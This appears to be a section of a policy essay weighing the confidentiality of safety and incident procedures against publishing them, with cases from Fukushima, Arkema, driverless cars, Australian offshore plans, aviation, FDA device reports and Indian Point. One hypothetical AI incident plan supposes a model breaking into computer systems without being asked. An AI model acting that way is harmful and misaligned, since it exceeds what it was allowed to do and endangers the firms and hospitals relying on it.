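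Plant staff turned to the severe accident manual, TEPCO's instructions for when normal emergency cooling has failed. The two legible phrases in the September table of contents referred to procedures they tried to use, one for pumping in water through the fire-fighting pipes and the other for venting gas from the reactor's containment. Operators would normally open the valves for the water procedure from the control room, but with no power, workers had to go into the reactor building and open them by hand.

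TEPCO's summary for Units 2 and 3 (2011) reached a similar result. After the tsunami, the operators could not use the severe accident manual as written. TEPCO had no record of anyone checking off the steps, but concluded that the operators had done nothing wrong. The summary adds that in an emergency, operators take the first urgent steps from memory and check them against the manual later, so a mistaken assumption in the manual also affects what they learn in training.

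On 25 October Fukano told the Diet committee that TEPCO could not use its severe accident manual because the manual assumed that power would be maintained. *NISA admits taking no measures against severe nuclear accidents* (2011) reports his answer. It was published by Japan Press Weekly, a news service close to the Japanese Communist Party, whose member had asked the question. TEPCO's in-house investigation also found that the manual relied on working emergency generators, according to Deccan Herald's *TEPCO finds own nuclear accident manual useless*. The Diet's independent commission reported in July 2012 that parts of the manual's diagrams were missing.

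The operators at Fukushima had access to the manuals, so the accident is not a clear case of a plan failing because the people who needed it couldn't read it. But confidentiality did prevent outsiders from criticizing the manuals. Even NISA had never obtained them before the accident, because Japanese law did not require it to approve them. Its officials said at the October press conference that they still saw no need to collect the manuals of every other nuclear plant, though they might reconsider when Japan revised its regulations.

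An outside reader might not have made any difference. Japan's published guidelines for reactor safety included the idea that a long blackout was too unlikely to plan for, and the Diet's commission found that regulators had asked the power companies to help write the justification for it. A critic who read TEPCO's manual in 2010 could have objected to the ten-hour assumption, but would also have been objecting to national policy.

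The argument that incident plans are harder to keep secret because they depend on outsiders applies better to the evacuation. The commission found that only about 20% of residents in the town that hosted the plant knew of the accident when the government ordered people within three kilometres to leave, more than six hours after the earthquake. Those residents needed a siren, a bus and a destination, and needed to know about them beforehand, but they didn't need the control room manual.

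### The fire at Arkema's plant in Texas

In August 2017 Hurricane Harvey flooded a chemical plant in Crosby, near Houston, owned by the French company Arkema. The plant made organic peroxides, which manufacturers use to produce plastics. Some of these chemicals break down and catch fire unless they stay cold. The flood cut off the electricity and then disabled the backup systems. Workers moved the peroxides into refrigerated trailers, but the rising water threatened the trailers too. The last staff left, and officials evacuated everyone within a mile and a half.

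Officials initially kept open a highway through the evacuation zone because rescuers needed it for the hurricane response. In the early hours of 31 August, the peroxides in one trailer broke down and burned, and the fumes drifted across the road. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies, reported that 21 people sought medical attention, including police officers who had driven through the fumes. More than 200 residents could not go home for about a week.

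Arkema had warned the public that a fire or explosion was likely and that it could not prevent one. But the head of its American business declined to release the plant's full chemical inventory, citing security. Texas had restricted public access to such inventories since 2014 and advised residents to ask the companies. On the morning of the first fire, the county sheriff called the smoke a non-toxic irritant, while the head of FEMA called it incredibly dangerous.

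Several emergency workers sued Arkema the following month, alleging that nobody had told them what they were breathing and that officers had fallen ill in the road. A later criminal case against the company and some of its managers ended without a conviction.

The Chemical Safety Board's 2018 report was mostly about flooding. Arkema had several ways to keep the peroxides cold, but one flood could disable all of them. Its insurer had warned about the flood risk a year earlier, but most employees investigators interviewed did not know about the warning. The board recommended that Harris County improve its training and make sure that people who have to cross an evacuation zone have protective equipment and a way to test the air.

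The case supports the argument only moderately. Emergency managers knew about the danger when they chose to leave the highway open, so a fuller plan might not have changed that decision. But an officer who had read one sentence about the fumes could at least have put on a mask. That sentence would have revealed no trade secret, and it probably wouldn't have helped a terrorist.

### What California's fire crews learn about driverless cars

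Since 2018 the California DMV has required companies that run cars without a driver to write a plan for police, fire and ambulance crews, who have no driver to talk to. For years the regulations called this a "law enforcement interaction plan". It must explain how to reach the company's remote staff at any hour, tell whether the car is driving itself, switch off self-driving, move the car out of the road, and handle its battery safely. The company gives a copy to the DMV, makes the information available to emergency services where its cars operate, and reviews the plan at least once a year.

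Companies also publish parts of these plans voluntarily. Waymo's website has a guide for emergency crews, with a telephone number they can call. Waymo sued to keep other answers about emergencies secret, so it evidently distinguished between what a firefighter should do to the car and how the car decides what to do. A firefighter may also want to know some of how the car decides, such as whether it will try to drive over a hose.

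Instructions alone did not stop driverless cars from getting in the way of emergency crews. San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of such incidents in 2023. The next year, California passed AB 1777, whose main requirements took effect in July 2026. Companies must now run a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and fit each car with a device that lets an official standing next to it talk to a person. Officials can also send a message marking an area as closed, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The police can issue the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule.

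The law moves some of the work from the fire crew back to the company. If one message keeps all the cars away, firefighters no longer have to remember a different procedure for each make. But the company needs enough people to answer the line. When a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent its remote staff so many requests for confirmation that some of the cars stopped and blocked traffic. A guide to moving one stalled car isn't much help with dozens at once, and a rehearsal might have exposed that gap sooner than another reader would have.

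### Dividing an AI company's plan by reader

The same approach can be tried on an AI incident plan. Suppose a frontier AI developer sells access to a model that writes and runs software for other firms, including a group of hospitals. The developer worries that somebody will use the model to break into computer systems, or that the model will do so without being asked. The responders are the government's cyber-security agency, the data centre that runs the model, and the security teams of affected firms.

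The table gives the widest group that should receive each item. The regulator can also read everything that goes to responders or the public.

| Item in the plan | Widest reader | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Address for reporting a suspected incident | The public | A stranger may notice the problem before the company does |
| Severity levels, defined by the harm done | The public | People who hear that an incident is "level 3" need to know what that means, and the company cannot quietly change the definition halfway through |
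| Deadline for warning affected firms, and what the warning will contain | The public | Firms can prepare their own response and complain if the warning is late |
| Direct number of the duty officer | Responders | They must reach somebody at three in the morning, and a public number would attract too many other calls |
| What customers should do if the model goes offline | Responders | The hospitals need a way to keep working, and the instructions differ between customers |
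| Which jobs carry the authority to shut down the model | Responders | An agency that wants a shutdown must know whom to ask, but it does not need employees' names or home addresses |
| Detection thresholds, such as how many suspicious requests trigger an alert | The regulator | An attacker could stay below them, but somebody outside the company should judge whether they are too high |
| Full results of the last drill | The regulator | They list weaknesses that the company has not yet fixed |
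| Passwords and network commands for isolating the model | The company alone | No outsider carries out these steps, and every extra copy is one more to steal |

Several of these choices are debatable. The company might not want the regulator to keep a copy of the detection thresholds, since a regulator's files can leak too. Inspectors could read them at the company's offices instead, as NRC staff do with reactor calculations. The public could also get the date of the last drill and whether the company met its targets, without the list of weaknesses. Instead of getting the passwords, the regulator can watch staff isolate the model during a drill and time them, and it would learn more from that than from a copy of the commands.

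Severity levels and detection thresholds are easy to mix up when drafting an incident plan. If the published plan defines a level 2 incident as "more than 200 blocked requests from one account in an hour", an attacker can stay below that limit. The company can avoid this by defining levels by their consequences, such as "an outsider has gained access to a customer's systems", and putting the numbers in a separate confidential annex. Separating them while writing the plan takes some care, but much less than redacting it afterwards.

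If an attacker is already reading an affected customer's email, a warning sent by email also reaches the attacker. The company therefore needs each customer's emergency telephone number before an incident, and customers need to know that such a call may come, or they may take it for a fraud. The company and its customers have to arrange this together, which they can't do if the customers have never heard of the plan.

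Dividing a plan also creates several versions, which can stop matching. The company might appoint a new duty officer and correct its own copy but forget the one at the cyber-security agency. BP's spill plan contained dead telephone numbers even though it wasn't divided. The simplest precaution is to keep one master document, produce every reader's version from it, and have the people who hold those versions ring the numbers a few times a year.

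## The arguments for keeping procedures confidential

The people who will act on an incident plan need to see it, but staff can follow most of a safety procedure without anyone outside the company seeing it. Companies and regulators give three reasons for keeping the text confidential: rivals would copy it, attackers would use it, and the people who write it would become less frank. Each reason applies to different information, so proving one does not justify withholding the whole document.

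### Competition

The competition argument has four steps:

1. A good safety procedure costs money to develop.
2. A rival who can read it can copy it for much less.
3. The company that paid for it then has higher costs than the rival and no better procedure.
4. A company that foresees this will spend less on its next procedure.

The first step is easy to support where safety depends on testing. Monsanto said the pesticide data in its Supreme Court case cost more than $23 million.

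The second step is weaker because much of a procedure describes a single site. The frozen-pea factory's valve numbers are useless to a rival with different pipes. General methods, such as how to test a gas detector, also spread through consultants and staff who change jobs. The oil companies with almost identical spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico had used the same contractor.

The third step assumes that companies compete on safety. Some do, such as airlines, which lose passengers if they have a bad safety record. But an accident at one company can also hurt its rivals. After the Deepwater Horizon sank, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for several months, including for companies that had not had a spill. In an industry where one company's accident can hurt the others, a company benefits when its rivals copy a procedure that works.

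Safety methods probably should not be a competitive asset at all. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent, yet it went on selling itself as the safe choice for decades. In 2019 Australia's offshore oil and gas regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), told companies in its industry magazine, *the Regulator*, that "solutions to safety issues should not be considered a competitive advantage".

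The magazine described three operators that had bought electrical equipment from abroad for areas where gas could ignite. All three found similar defects, and some of the equipment let in water. NOPSEMA saw little sign that the operators had discussed the problem with one another, and they dealt with it in different ways, with varying success. NOPSEMA did not establish that they were protecting a commercial advantage. Another operator told NOPSEMA that safety lessons reached other companies when staff moved between projects, which sounds more like neglect than a deliberate effort to withhold them.

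Where copying does discourage investment, the law can require the copier to pay. The pesticide law in the Monsanto case required later applicants to offer compensation for using another company's data. Such a scheme rewards the company that did the work without keeping the results secret, although someone has to set the price.

### Australia's published environment plans

The regulator NOPSEMA must accept several documents before a company can drill for oil or gas in Australia's federal waters. The safety case covers dangers to the workforce (NOPSEMA 2022). The environment plan covers risks to the sea and includes an incident plan for oil spills. Since 25 April 2019, NOPSEMA has had to publish environment plans in full, both when a company submits one and when the agency accepts it, but safety cases stay unpublished.

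The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2019) says that publication should show people, among other things, how a company has prepared for a major accident. NOPSEMA first has five business days to check that the plan covers every required subject. If the plan is for exploratory drilling or a seismic survey (which maps the rock under the seabed with sound waves), the public then has 30 days to comment before the assessment begins. The Australian Government's *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Environment) Regulations 2023* (2023) replaced the earlier rules but kept the duty to publish accepted plans.

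The rules still let NOPSEMA withhold "sensitive information", but this exception mainly protects people outside the company. It covers the personal details of people who were consulted or who commented, and anything they asked NOPSEMA not to publish. For example, a fishing business might want to hide where it fishes, or a community might want to protect culturally sensitive information about a place. The company puts this material and the full consultation responses in a separate part of the plan, which NOPSEMA reads but does not publish.

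A company has no equivalent right to withhold its own information. According to NOPSEMA's *Environment plan assessment* (2019), the exception does not cover details of the activity or its risks that come from the company or its contractors. These may include details they consider "commercial and in confidence", if the company needs them to show that it has reduced the risks far enough. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, let a company mark the information it considers secret and swear an affidavit about it.

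Companies can still keep out the material that would be easiest to copy. When they asked, before the rule took effect, whether they would have to publish the internal procedures and standards their plans mention, NOPSEMA said no, as long as the plan described each procedure's key features, such as the limits it sets. The spill plan has to be available in full, but readers can't tell from it whether the company has practised its response. When NOPSEMA inspected how 13 companies tested their spill arrangements, it made 40 recommendations, including 11 about the timing of tests and 9 about tests of the outside contractors who would help in a spill.

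The industry publicly supported the change. In a 2019 press release, *Transparency essential for building community trust*, the oil and gas producers' association APPEA said that greater openness would give people clearer evidence of how companies operate and how the government regulates them. The association, now called Australian Energy Producers, objected to a later proposal in New South Wales to publish companies' climate plans. In *NSW EPAs proposed Climate Change Licensee Requirements* (2025), it said that mandatory publication raised concerns about commercial confidentiality. Those plans would contain ten-year forecasts and targets, which could reveal much more about a company's business to a rival than a spill plan does.

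There is little evidence about what publication has done since 2019. The Department of Industry's *2020 Statutory Review* of NOPSEMA (2021), conducted by the consultancy Deloitte, mainly covered 2015 to 2019, which included only the first eight months of the rule. Companies had mixed views and said that writing plans the public could follow took more effort. Deloitte also suggested that publication might have contributed to commercial fishers' falling trust in NOPSEMA, because it drew their attention to the risks of drilling and surveys near their fishing grounds. WAFIC's *Offshore Stakeholder Consultation*, a notice from Western Australia's fishing industry council, had earlier called the rule "excellent news" because fishers could check the full plans. Their trust may have fallen because they had read the plans, which isn't necessarily a bad result.

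None of these reactions concerned rivals copying a method, and nobody seems to have measured whether companies invested less in their plans after 2019. A simple comparison of the years before and after would be hard to interpret because many companies had to submit five-year revisions in 2019, and NOPSEMA began publishing its enforcement directions the same year.

The Australian rule is also a limited test of the competition argument, because companies did not have to publish their detailed internal procedures and NOPSEMA can refuse a plan if a company cuts its effort too far. The argument is more persuasive for work the law does not require, since a company can stop doing it.

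### Security

The security argument depends on two premises, that attackers read what companies publish and that what they read makes an attack easier. Some evidence for the first comes from an al-Qaeda training manual that British police found in Manchester in 2000. It claimed that readers could gather at least 80% of what they needed to know about an enemy from public sources. The figure may be invented, but the advice shows that the writer expected attackers to consult such sources.

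American banking provides good evidence for the second premise. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and this limit is public. Splitting money into smaller deposits to avoid a report became so common that Congress made it a crime in 1986. Banks also look for suspicious patterns below the limit, and they do not publish the settings they use.

The usual objection to confidentiality comes from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained the whole system except the key. The key is a small piece of secret information, such as a password, that the sender and receiver use to encode and decode messages. Many soldiers have to know how a cipher works, so an army cannot expect to keep the method secret for long. It can change a stolen key overnight, but replacing the whole system might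 take years.

Modern experience supports Kerckhoffs's principle. Police and emergency services in many countries use a radio standard called TETRA, whose encryption methods stayed secret for more than 25 years. In 2023 Dutch researchers announced that they had extracted the methods from a radio and found that one of them shortened its 80-bit key to 32 bits, so an ordinary computer could break it in about a minute. Secrecy had hidden the weakness from the people who relied on the radios without stopping capable attackers from finding it.

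Much of a safety procedure can still work after it becomes public, as Kerckhoffs wanted ciphers to do. An airlock whose two doors cannot open at the same time works just as well when an intruder knows about it, and so does a rule that two people must approve any change to a reactor's settings. A company that says publishing such a rule would make it ineffective probably needs a better rule.

Detection thresholds are more like keys than designs because a company can change them if they leak. It can disclose that it monitors failed logins but keep secret the number that triggers an alarm.

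Names and physical layouts cause more difficulty because a company cannot easily replace them. A criminal who learns which engineer can open a control room may threaten that engineer's family. A plant cannot move its cooling pumps after someone publishes a drawing of them. In principle, its designers should have protected the pumps well enough that the drawing would not matter. If they did not, secrecy is a reasonable temporary defence while the company builds a better one, though former employees will still know where the pumps are.

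The value of secrecy also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Peter Swire, an American law professor, argued in 2004 that secrecy protects software less than it protects physical sites, because attackers can test software repeatedly and share what they learn. A burglar at a nuclear plant may get only one attempt. An online service falls somewhere between the two, because an outsider can probe for a detection threshold, but each probe gives the company a chance to notice.

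The security argument supports withholding specific numbers, names and drawings. Someone outside the company still has to check that the redactions match the reason given, as Japan's nuclear regulator eventually did with TEPCO's manuals.

### Candour

The candour argument is mainly about people, who may fear embarrassment or punishment if they describe a problem honestly:

1. The people who know most about a mistake or a weak procedure are often the ones who would get the blame for it.
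2. They will write less, or write more vaguely, if they expect the public to read it.
3. A regulator can't correct a problem that nobody has told it about.

Aviation provides the best evidence. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped after making the same mistake. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn those at other airlines.

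The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it reports of mistakes and hazards. NASA's analysts can phone the reporter with questions before they remove the identifying details and return the slip with the reporter's name on it. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty.

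The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This doesn't show how much of the frankness comes from confidentiality, because reporters also gain protection from punishment. In Denmark, a 2001 law made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. The Danish air traffic control service said it received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Here too, controllers might have reported nearly as much with only one of the two protections.

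American airlines also share data that their aircraft record on routine flights, which can reveal, for example, that crews often approach a certain runway too fast. In 1997 Congress's auditors found that worries about the release of this data were the main obstacle to airlines setting up such programmes. A 1996 law already allowed the FAA to withhold safety information that companies volunteered, if disclosure would discourage them from providing it. The FAA issued detailed rules in 2001, and most large airlines later joined. The timing fits the candour argument, although airlines would have had reason to ask for secrecy even if they were willing to share the data without it.

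Candid data are useful only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found, in records from October 2021 to December 2024, more than 15,000 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The head of the investigating agency said the FAA could have used the information at any time.

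### The hidden device reports

The strongest evidence against the candour argument comes from medical devices. American manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their products. The FDA normally puts these reports in a public database that doctors and researchers can search. From the late 1990s, its alternative summary reporting programme let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead, which the FDA did not publish. Manufacturers still had to report deaths individually.

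In March 2019 Kaiser Health News, a non-profit news service, revealed that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents through the programme since 2016. In June the FDA released the old files, which covered about 5.7 million incidents over some 20 years.

Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue inside the body, show why this mattered. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden files received nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. One surgeon, Douglas Kwazneski, had found little in the public database when he searched it after a stapler jammed during an operation. He then surveyed other surgeons, and more than two-thirds said they had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

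The FDA later counted nearly 110,000 stapler incidents from 2011 to 2018, including 412 deaths and more than 11,000 serious injuries. These figures do not give a failure rate, because they leave out the operations that went well, and a report does not prove that the stapler caused the harm. But a surgeon who saw thousands of reports a year would have had more reason to keep a spare stapler ready than one who saw 84. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and tightened its rules for staplers used inside the body in 2021.

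Defenders of confidentiality can fairly reply that the FDA created the programme to spend less time on familiar problems, not to encourage frankness, and that manufacturers had a legal duty to report anyway. The case therefore doesn't disprove the claim that people report more when they expect secrecy, but it does show what can go wrong when the regulator hears about a problem and the product's users don't.

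NASA and the FDA also kept different things secret. NASA hides the reporter's name but publishes many of the reports in a searchable database, along with a monthly newsletter, so pilots can learn from each other's mistakes without knowing who made them. The FDA hid the events, so surgeons couldn't learn from them. NASA's program, the best-known example of confidential reporting, therefore supports hiding names much more than it supports hiding what happened. Airline flight data fall between these cases, because airlines and the FAA study the events together but the public sees very little.

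The candour argument is harder to apply to a safety procedure, because the company is the author and removing its name may not conceal much. It is reasonable to worry that engineers might leave a weakness out of a hazard analysis if a newspaper or an opposing lawyer could quote it. But confidentiality doesn't guarantee that they will include it. The people who prepared the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft were not writing for the public, and they still assumed the aircraft was safe.

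### When more readers make up for fewer reports

Whether publication is worth the loss of some reports depends on how many reports are lost and how many fixes each remaining report leads to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staff at several hundred factories with ammonia freezers report mistakes and faults to a regulator. If the regulator keeps the reports confidential, it receives 100 a year, and each leads three factories to fix something, for a total of 300 fixes. If it publishes them with names, staff file only 60, but each leads eight factories to fix something, for a total of 480.

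The number of fixes is the number of reports multiplied by the number of factories that act on each one. Confidentiality produces 300 fixes and publication produces 480. With these figures, publication could reduce the number of reports by more than half and still produce more fixes, as long as staff filed at least 38.

This calculation gives every report equal weight, but the missing ones may be the most important, because people have the most to fear from admitting serious mistakes. Suppose ten of the 100 confidential reports describe faults that could kill somebody, and only two of those ten would be made if reports were published with names. The table adds a third arrangement, in which the regulator publishes the events but removes the names.

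| Arrangement | Reports a year | Reports of deadly faults | Factories that act on each report | Fixes to deadly faults | Other fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | 100 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 270 |
| Published with names | 60 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 464 |
| Published without names | 90 | 9 | 7 | 63 | 567 |

With these invented figures, publishing with names now leads to 194 more ordinary fixes than confidentiality but 14 fewer fixes to deadly faults. Confidentiality is better if fixing one deadly fault is worth more than about 14 ordinary fixes, which it may well be. Publishing without names leads to the most fixes of both kinds, but only because the figures assume that most staff would trust it.

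That assumption is reasonable when a reporter is one of hundreds of thousands of pilots. In an industry with five companies, readers could often guess where an event took place even without a name. Staff might report as little as they would if the regulator published everything. Removing more detail to protect them would leave other companies less to learn from.

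## The arguments for making procedures public

Publishing a procedure improves safety only if readers act on it. They might find a mistake, judge the company by what it wrote, decide whether they accept the risk, or copy a method that works. Each of these uses supports a separate argument for publication, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

### Outsiders can find mistakes

The argument from error-finding has three steps:

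1. A company and its regulator can make the same mistake, because they often use the same methods and the regulator usually starts from the company's analysis.
2. Somebody who worked on neither analysis is more likely to notice it.
3. That person can only do so after reading the analysis.

A gas pipeline beside the Indian Point nuclear plant, 24 miles north of New York City, is a well-documented example. Two pipelines already crossed the site when a gas company applied in February 2014 to build a third, which would be 42 inches wide and run at higher pressure. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had to approve the pipeline, and it relied on the NRC to judge the danger to the reactors. Entergy, the plant's owner, hired consultants to study a possible fire or explosion and concluded that the pipeline would not significantly reduce safety. A scientist at the NRC did his own calculations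 and agreed. FERC approved the pipeline in March 2015, and it went into use in January 2017.

In October 2014 an outside engineer petitioned the NRC to take enforcement action against Entergy over its hazard analysis. S&P Global (2020) traced the petition to consultants for the nearby town of Cortlandt. The analysis was not public, so the engineer filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC released two versions of its scientist's review, the *Safety Review and Confirmatory Analysis*. In one, it withheld the whole technical evaluation, saying the text could help a terrorist. In the other, released under a separate request, it removed most of the figures but left the method readable.

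A reader of the second copy can see that the scientist assumed the pipeline's operators would close the valves within three minutes of a rupture. He estimated the escaping gas with ALOHA, a computer program that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) developed for emergency crews at chemical spills. He then converted the gas into an equivalent mass of TNT and worked out how far away the blast would become tolerable:

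- TNT equivalent (kg) = mass of gas (kg) × 50,030 × Y ÷ 4,500
- Safe distance (feet) = 45 × the cube root of the TNT equivalent in pounds

Y is the yield factor, the share of the gas's energy that goes into the blast. The NRC blacked out its value, although the agency's published guide lists it in a table. The same guide has 4,420 where the scientist used 4,500.

The engineer challenged the three-minute assumption, the use of ALOHA and the changes to the formula. A pipeline expert who came with him to a meeting at the NRC explained that pressure in a long pipe falls slowly after a break, so operators in Houston might need 20 minutes to recognise one. The NRC responded by announcing a tougher test, in which gas escaped for an hour, and reported that the result barely changed.

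This puzzled the engineer because an hour's release contains 20 times as much gas as a three-minute release. The cube root of 20 is about 2.7, so the safe distance should have grown from 1,100 feet to about 3,000. The NRC replied that natural gas rises and disperses, so an hour's worth would never be in one place to explode. It had already rejected his petition in September 2015, and in November it answered his 39 written questions without changing its conclusion.

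### What the Inspector General found

The NRC's Office of the Inspector General reported on the engineer's complaint in February 2020. *Concerns Pertaining to Gas Transmission Lines* explained that the two results were so similar because the scientist had based both on one minute of escaping gas.

The pipeline company told the investigators that it would need at least six minutes to close the valves after detecting a leak, and that the valves it would close were about 14 miles apart, not three miles as the NRC had assumed. NOAA told them that ALOHA was not designed for gas at such high pressure, for buried pipes, or for a pipe leaking from both broken ends. The NRC had also assured the engineer that a qualified colleague had reviewed the scientist's work. That colleague had spent about eight hours reviewing, almost all of it on Entergy's analysis, and had told managers that somebody else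 was better qualified.

For the underground section closest to the plant, the scientist had run four calculations. The first used the maximum release rate and gave no credit for the pipe's extra protection, such as thicker walls and concrete mats. Under those assumptions, some safety equipment was too close to the blast. He then tried a lower release rate and a 65% credit for the protection, first separately and then together. Only the fourth calculation, which combined them, put all the equipment at a safe distance, and he stopped there. He had no data to support the 65%. A senior NRC manager said that "engineering judgment does not mean winging it" and objected that the protection makes a rupture less likely but does not weaken the blast.

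Some errors were more serious than others. The safe distance depends on a cube root, so a small error in the amount of gas changes it very little. The table applies the formula to the 1,100 feet in the engineer's example.

| Change to the calculation | Corrected distance |
|---|---|
| Use 4,420 as in the guide, not 4,500 | About 1,107 feet |
| Add the 9% of the gas that NOAA thought ALOHA had missed | About 1,135 feet |
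| Count gas from both broken ends, not one | About 1,390 feet |
| Count 20 times as much gas, as the engineer proposed | About 3,000 feet, if none of it disperses |

The wrong constant was the easiest error to spot, but it hardly matters. The amount of gas matters much more, and the NRC had inaccurately described its work on the amount.

### Was the plant safe?

The NRC's chairman ordered a new review, and a team that included outside specialists finished it in 45 days. In the memo *Concerns Pertaining to Gas Transmission Lines*, the agency's top manager accepted the team's finding that Entergy and the NRC had both used "optimistic assumptions" but that the reactors would remain safe if the pipe ruptured (Doane, 2020). NRC (2020) reasoned that a rupture near the plant was very unlikely and that the safety systems were well outside the area that heat, pressure or flying debris could reach.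 The agency asked Entergy to revisit its assumptions and told its own offices to improve their peer reviews and their handling of petitions.

Doane's letter to New York's utility regulator put the team's estimate of how often such pipelines rupture at about 2 in 100,000 per mile each year. That was still around four times the rate of complete breaks implied by the scientist's review, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of a rupture.

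Some residents' representatives remained unconvinced. In *Public Release of Entergy's Revised Algonquin Pipeline Analysis*, Harckham (2020), a state senator whose district included the plant, quoted researchers at Sandia National Laboratories who had advised the team. They found that a flammable cloud could reach the plant's fenced security area six to seven minutes after a rupture. The pipeline company estimated that its staff needed about eight minutes to diagnose a rupture and close a valve. Sandia's finding doesn't prove the NRC wrong, because a cloud at the fence would not necessarily disable the equipment inside. Harckham asked the NRC to publish Entergy's revised analysis so that residents could check it.

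The last two reactors closed in 2020 and 2021. The federal pipeline regulator then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to study the pipeline's risks during the plant's dismantling. According to PHMSA (2022), the laboratory's review included documents supplied by concerned citizens.

Indian Point is good evidence that outsiders can find errors that a company and its regulator have both missed, though not that they prevented an accident, because the agency reached the same conclusion about safety after correcting its work. The engineer could see that the three-minute and one-hour results were suspiciously close, but only investigators with access to the scientist's calculations could find out why. They reported more than three years after the pipeline opened.

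### Do most comments waste time?

Critics of publication object that few outsiders are as well informed as this engineer, and that regulators also have to answer less informed people. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) reports that the public filed 38 petitions asking the NRC to act against a company between fiscal years 2013 and 2016, and that the agency issued no orders in response. Some staff had spent more than 150 hours on a single petition.

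If all 38 petitions had taken 150 hours each, the total would be 5,700 hours, or about three years of one person's work spread over four years. The total could be higher, since several people may work on one petition. A national nuclear regulator probably has enough staff for this, but a small agency with two engineers might not.

The absence of orders is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out any other action the NRC took. The number of successful petitions also depends partly on how well the agency assesses them. The NRC rejected the Indian Point petition, which was filed during the same period, even though its Inspector General later called the concerns "relevant and on point". Some petitioners complained to the auditors that the staff who reviewed their petitions had made the original decisions.

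A regulator can reduce the work of handling objections without keeping the file secret, for example by requiring critics to identify the page and the assumption they dispute. It can also give the petition to staff who did not work on the original analysis. This would have taken little effort at Indian Point, where the NRC asked the same scientist to check the objection to his own calculation.

### Companies may behave better when people are watching

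Publication could also improve safety if no reader ever found a technical error:

1. Companies care what customers, neighbours and investors think of them.
2. These people can reward or punish a company if they can see how it performs.
3. A company that expects this will try to perform better.

The best-known evidence comes from drinking water. Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to give customers an annual report listing contaminants and any violations of health standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people have to mail it, while smaller ones can often use cheaper methods, such as printing it in a newspaper. In *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), the economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead compared how violations changed in these two groups, using data on 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that mailing the report reduced total violations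 by 30 to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57%.

These are large effects, especially as most households cannot switch to another water company. Suppliers may have feared angry calls, bad press or trouble with local politicians. But large suppliers differ from small ones in other ways, such as how easily they can pay for new equipment, and the study covers only one state. Suppliers also take their own water samples, and in 2009 Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe found signs that some in Massachusetts took extra samples to dilute a bad bacteria result and avoid a violation. Some of the fall in recorded violations may therefore not reflect cleaner water.

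Evidence for other well-known disclosure schemes has weakened. Jin and Leslie (2003) attributed a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning to the hygiene grades that Los Angeles restaurants began displaying in 1998. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the data in 2019 and found a similar fall in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across the region before the grades were introduced.

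Applying even the water study to safety procedures is risky, because the suppliers published results, whereas a procedure describes what a company intends to do. A customer can understand "two violations last year" without training and compare it with the year before. A water supplier could improve its report only by having fewer violations or by manipulating its samples, but a factory can quickly improve its published procedure by rewriting it.

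A published procedure gives people a standard to judge results against. If a frozen-pea factory publishes a target of five minutes for closing its valves, a drill that takes fourteen minutes breaks a public promise. The law can sometimes punish companies for breaking such promises. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, has for decades treated a company that breaks its own published privacy policy as deceiving its customers. The argument that publication disciplines companies is therefore stronger when they publish the results of following a procedure along with the procedure itself.

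### People exposed to a risk may have a right to know

The arguments from error-finding and discipline would fail if publication turned out not to make anyone safer. The argument from consent would not:

1. Someone whom an activity might kill is owed a justification for it, especially if others run it and take the profits.
2. Part of the justification is how the company controls the danger.
3. Nobody can accept or dispute a justification they haven't seen.

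A surgeon has to explain an operation and its risks even to a patient who could not spot a mistake in the plan, because it is the patient's body. A family living beside a chemical plant has a similar claim to an explanation and, unlike the patient, may get no benefit from the risk.

The comparison with medical consent fails in one respect, because a patient can refuse an operation, but a power station could never open if each of its neighbours had a veto. The argument therefore supports only a right to an explanation, which people can use to object, vote, buy insurance or move house.

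Defenders of confidential review reply that a regulator already receives the explanation on the public's behalf. People elect a legislature, which sets up the regulator, which reads the procedure. Very few residents of Cortlandt could check a blast calculation, just as few people who fly could check the design of a wing. Defenders argue that representation should be good enough for decisions about valves if it is good enough for decisions about taxes and wars.

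This is a good reply when four conditions hold:

- The regulator examines the procedure and does not just receive it.
- It can refuse permission without depending on the company's goodwill.
- The people at risk can influence who runs it.
- It tells them truthfully what it checked, so that they know whether to keep trusting it.

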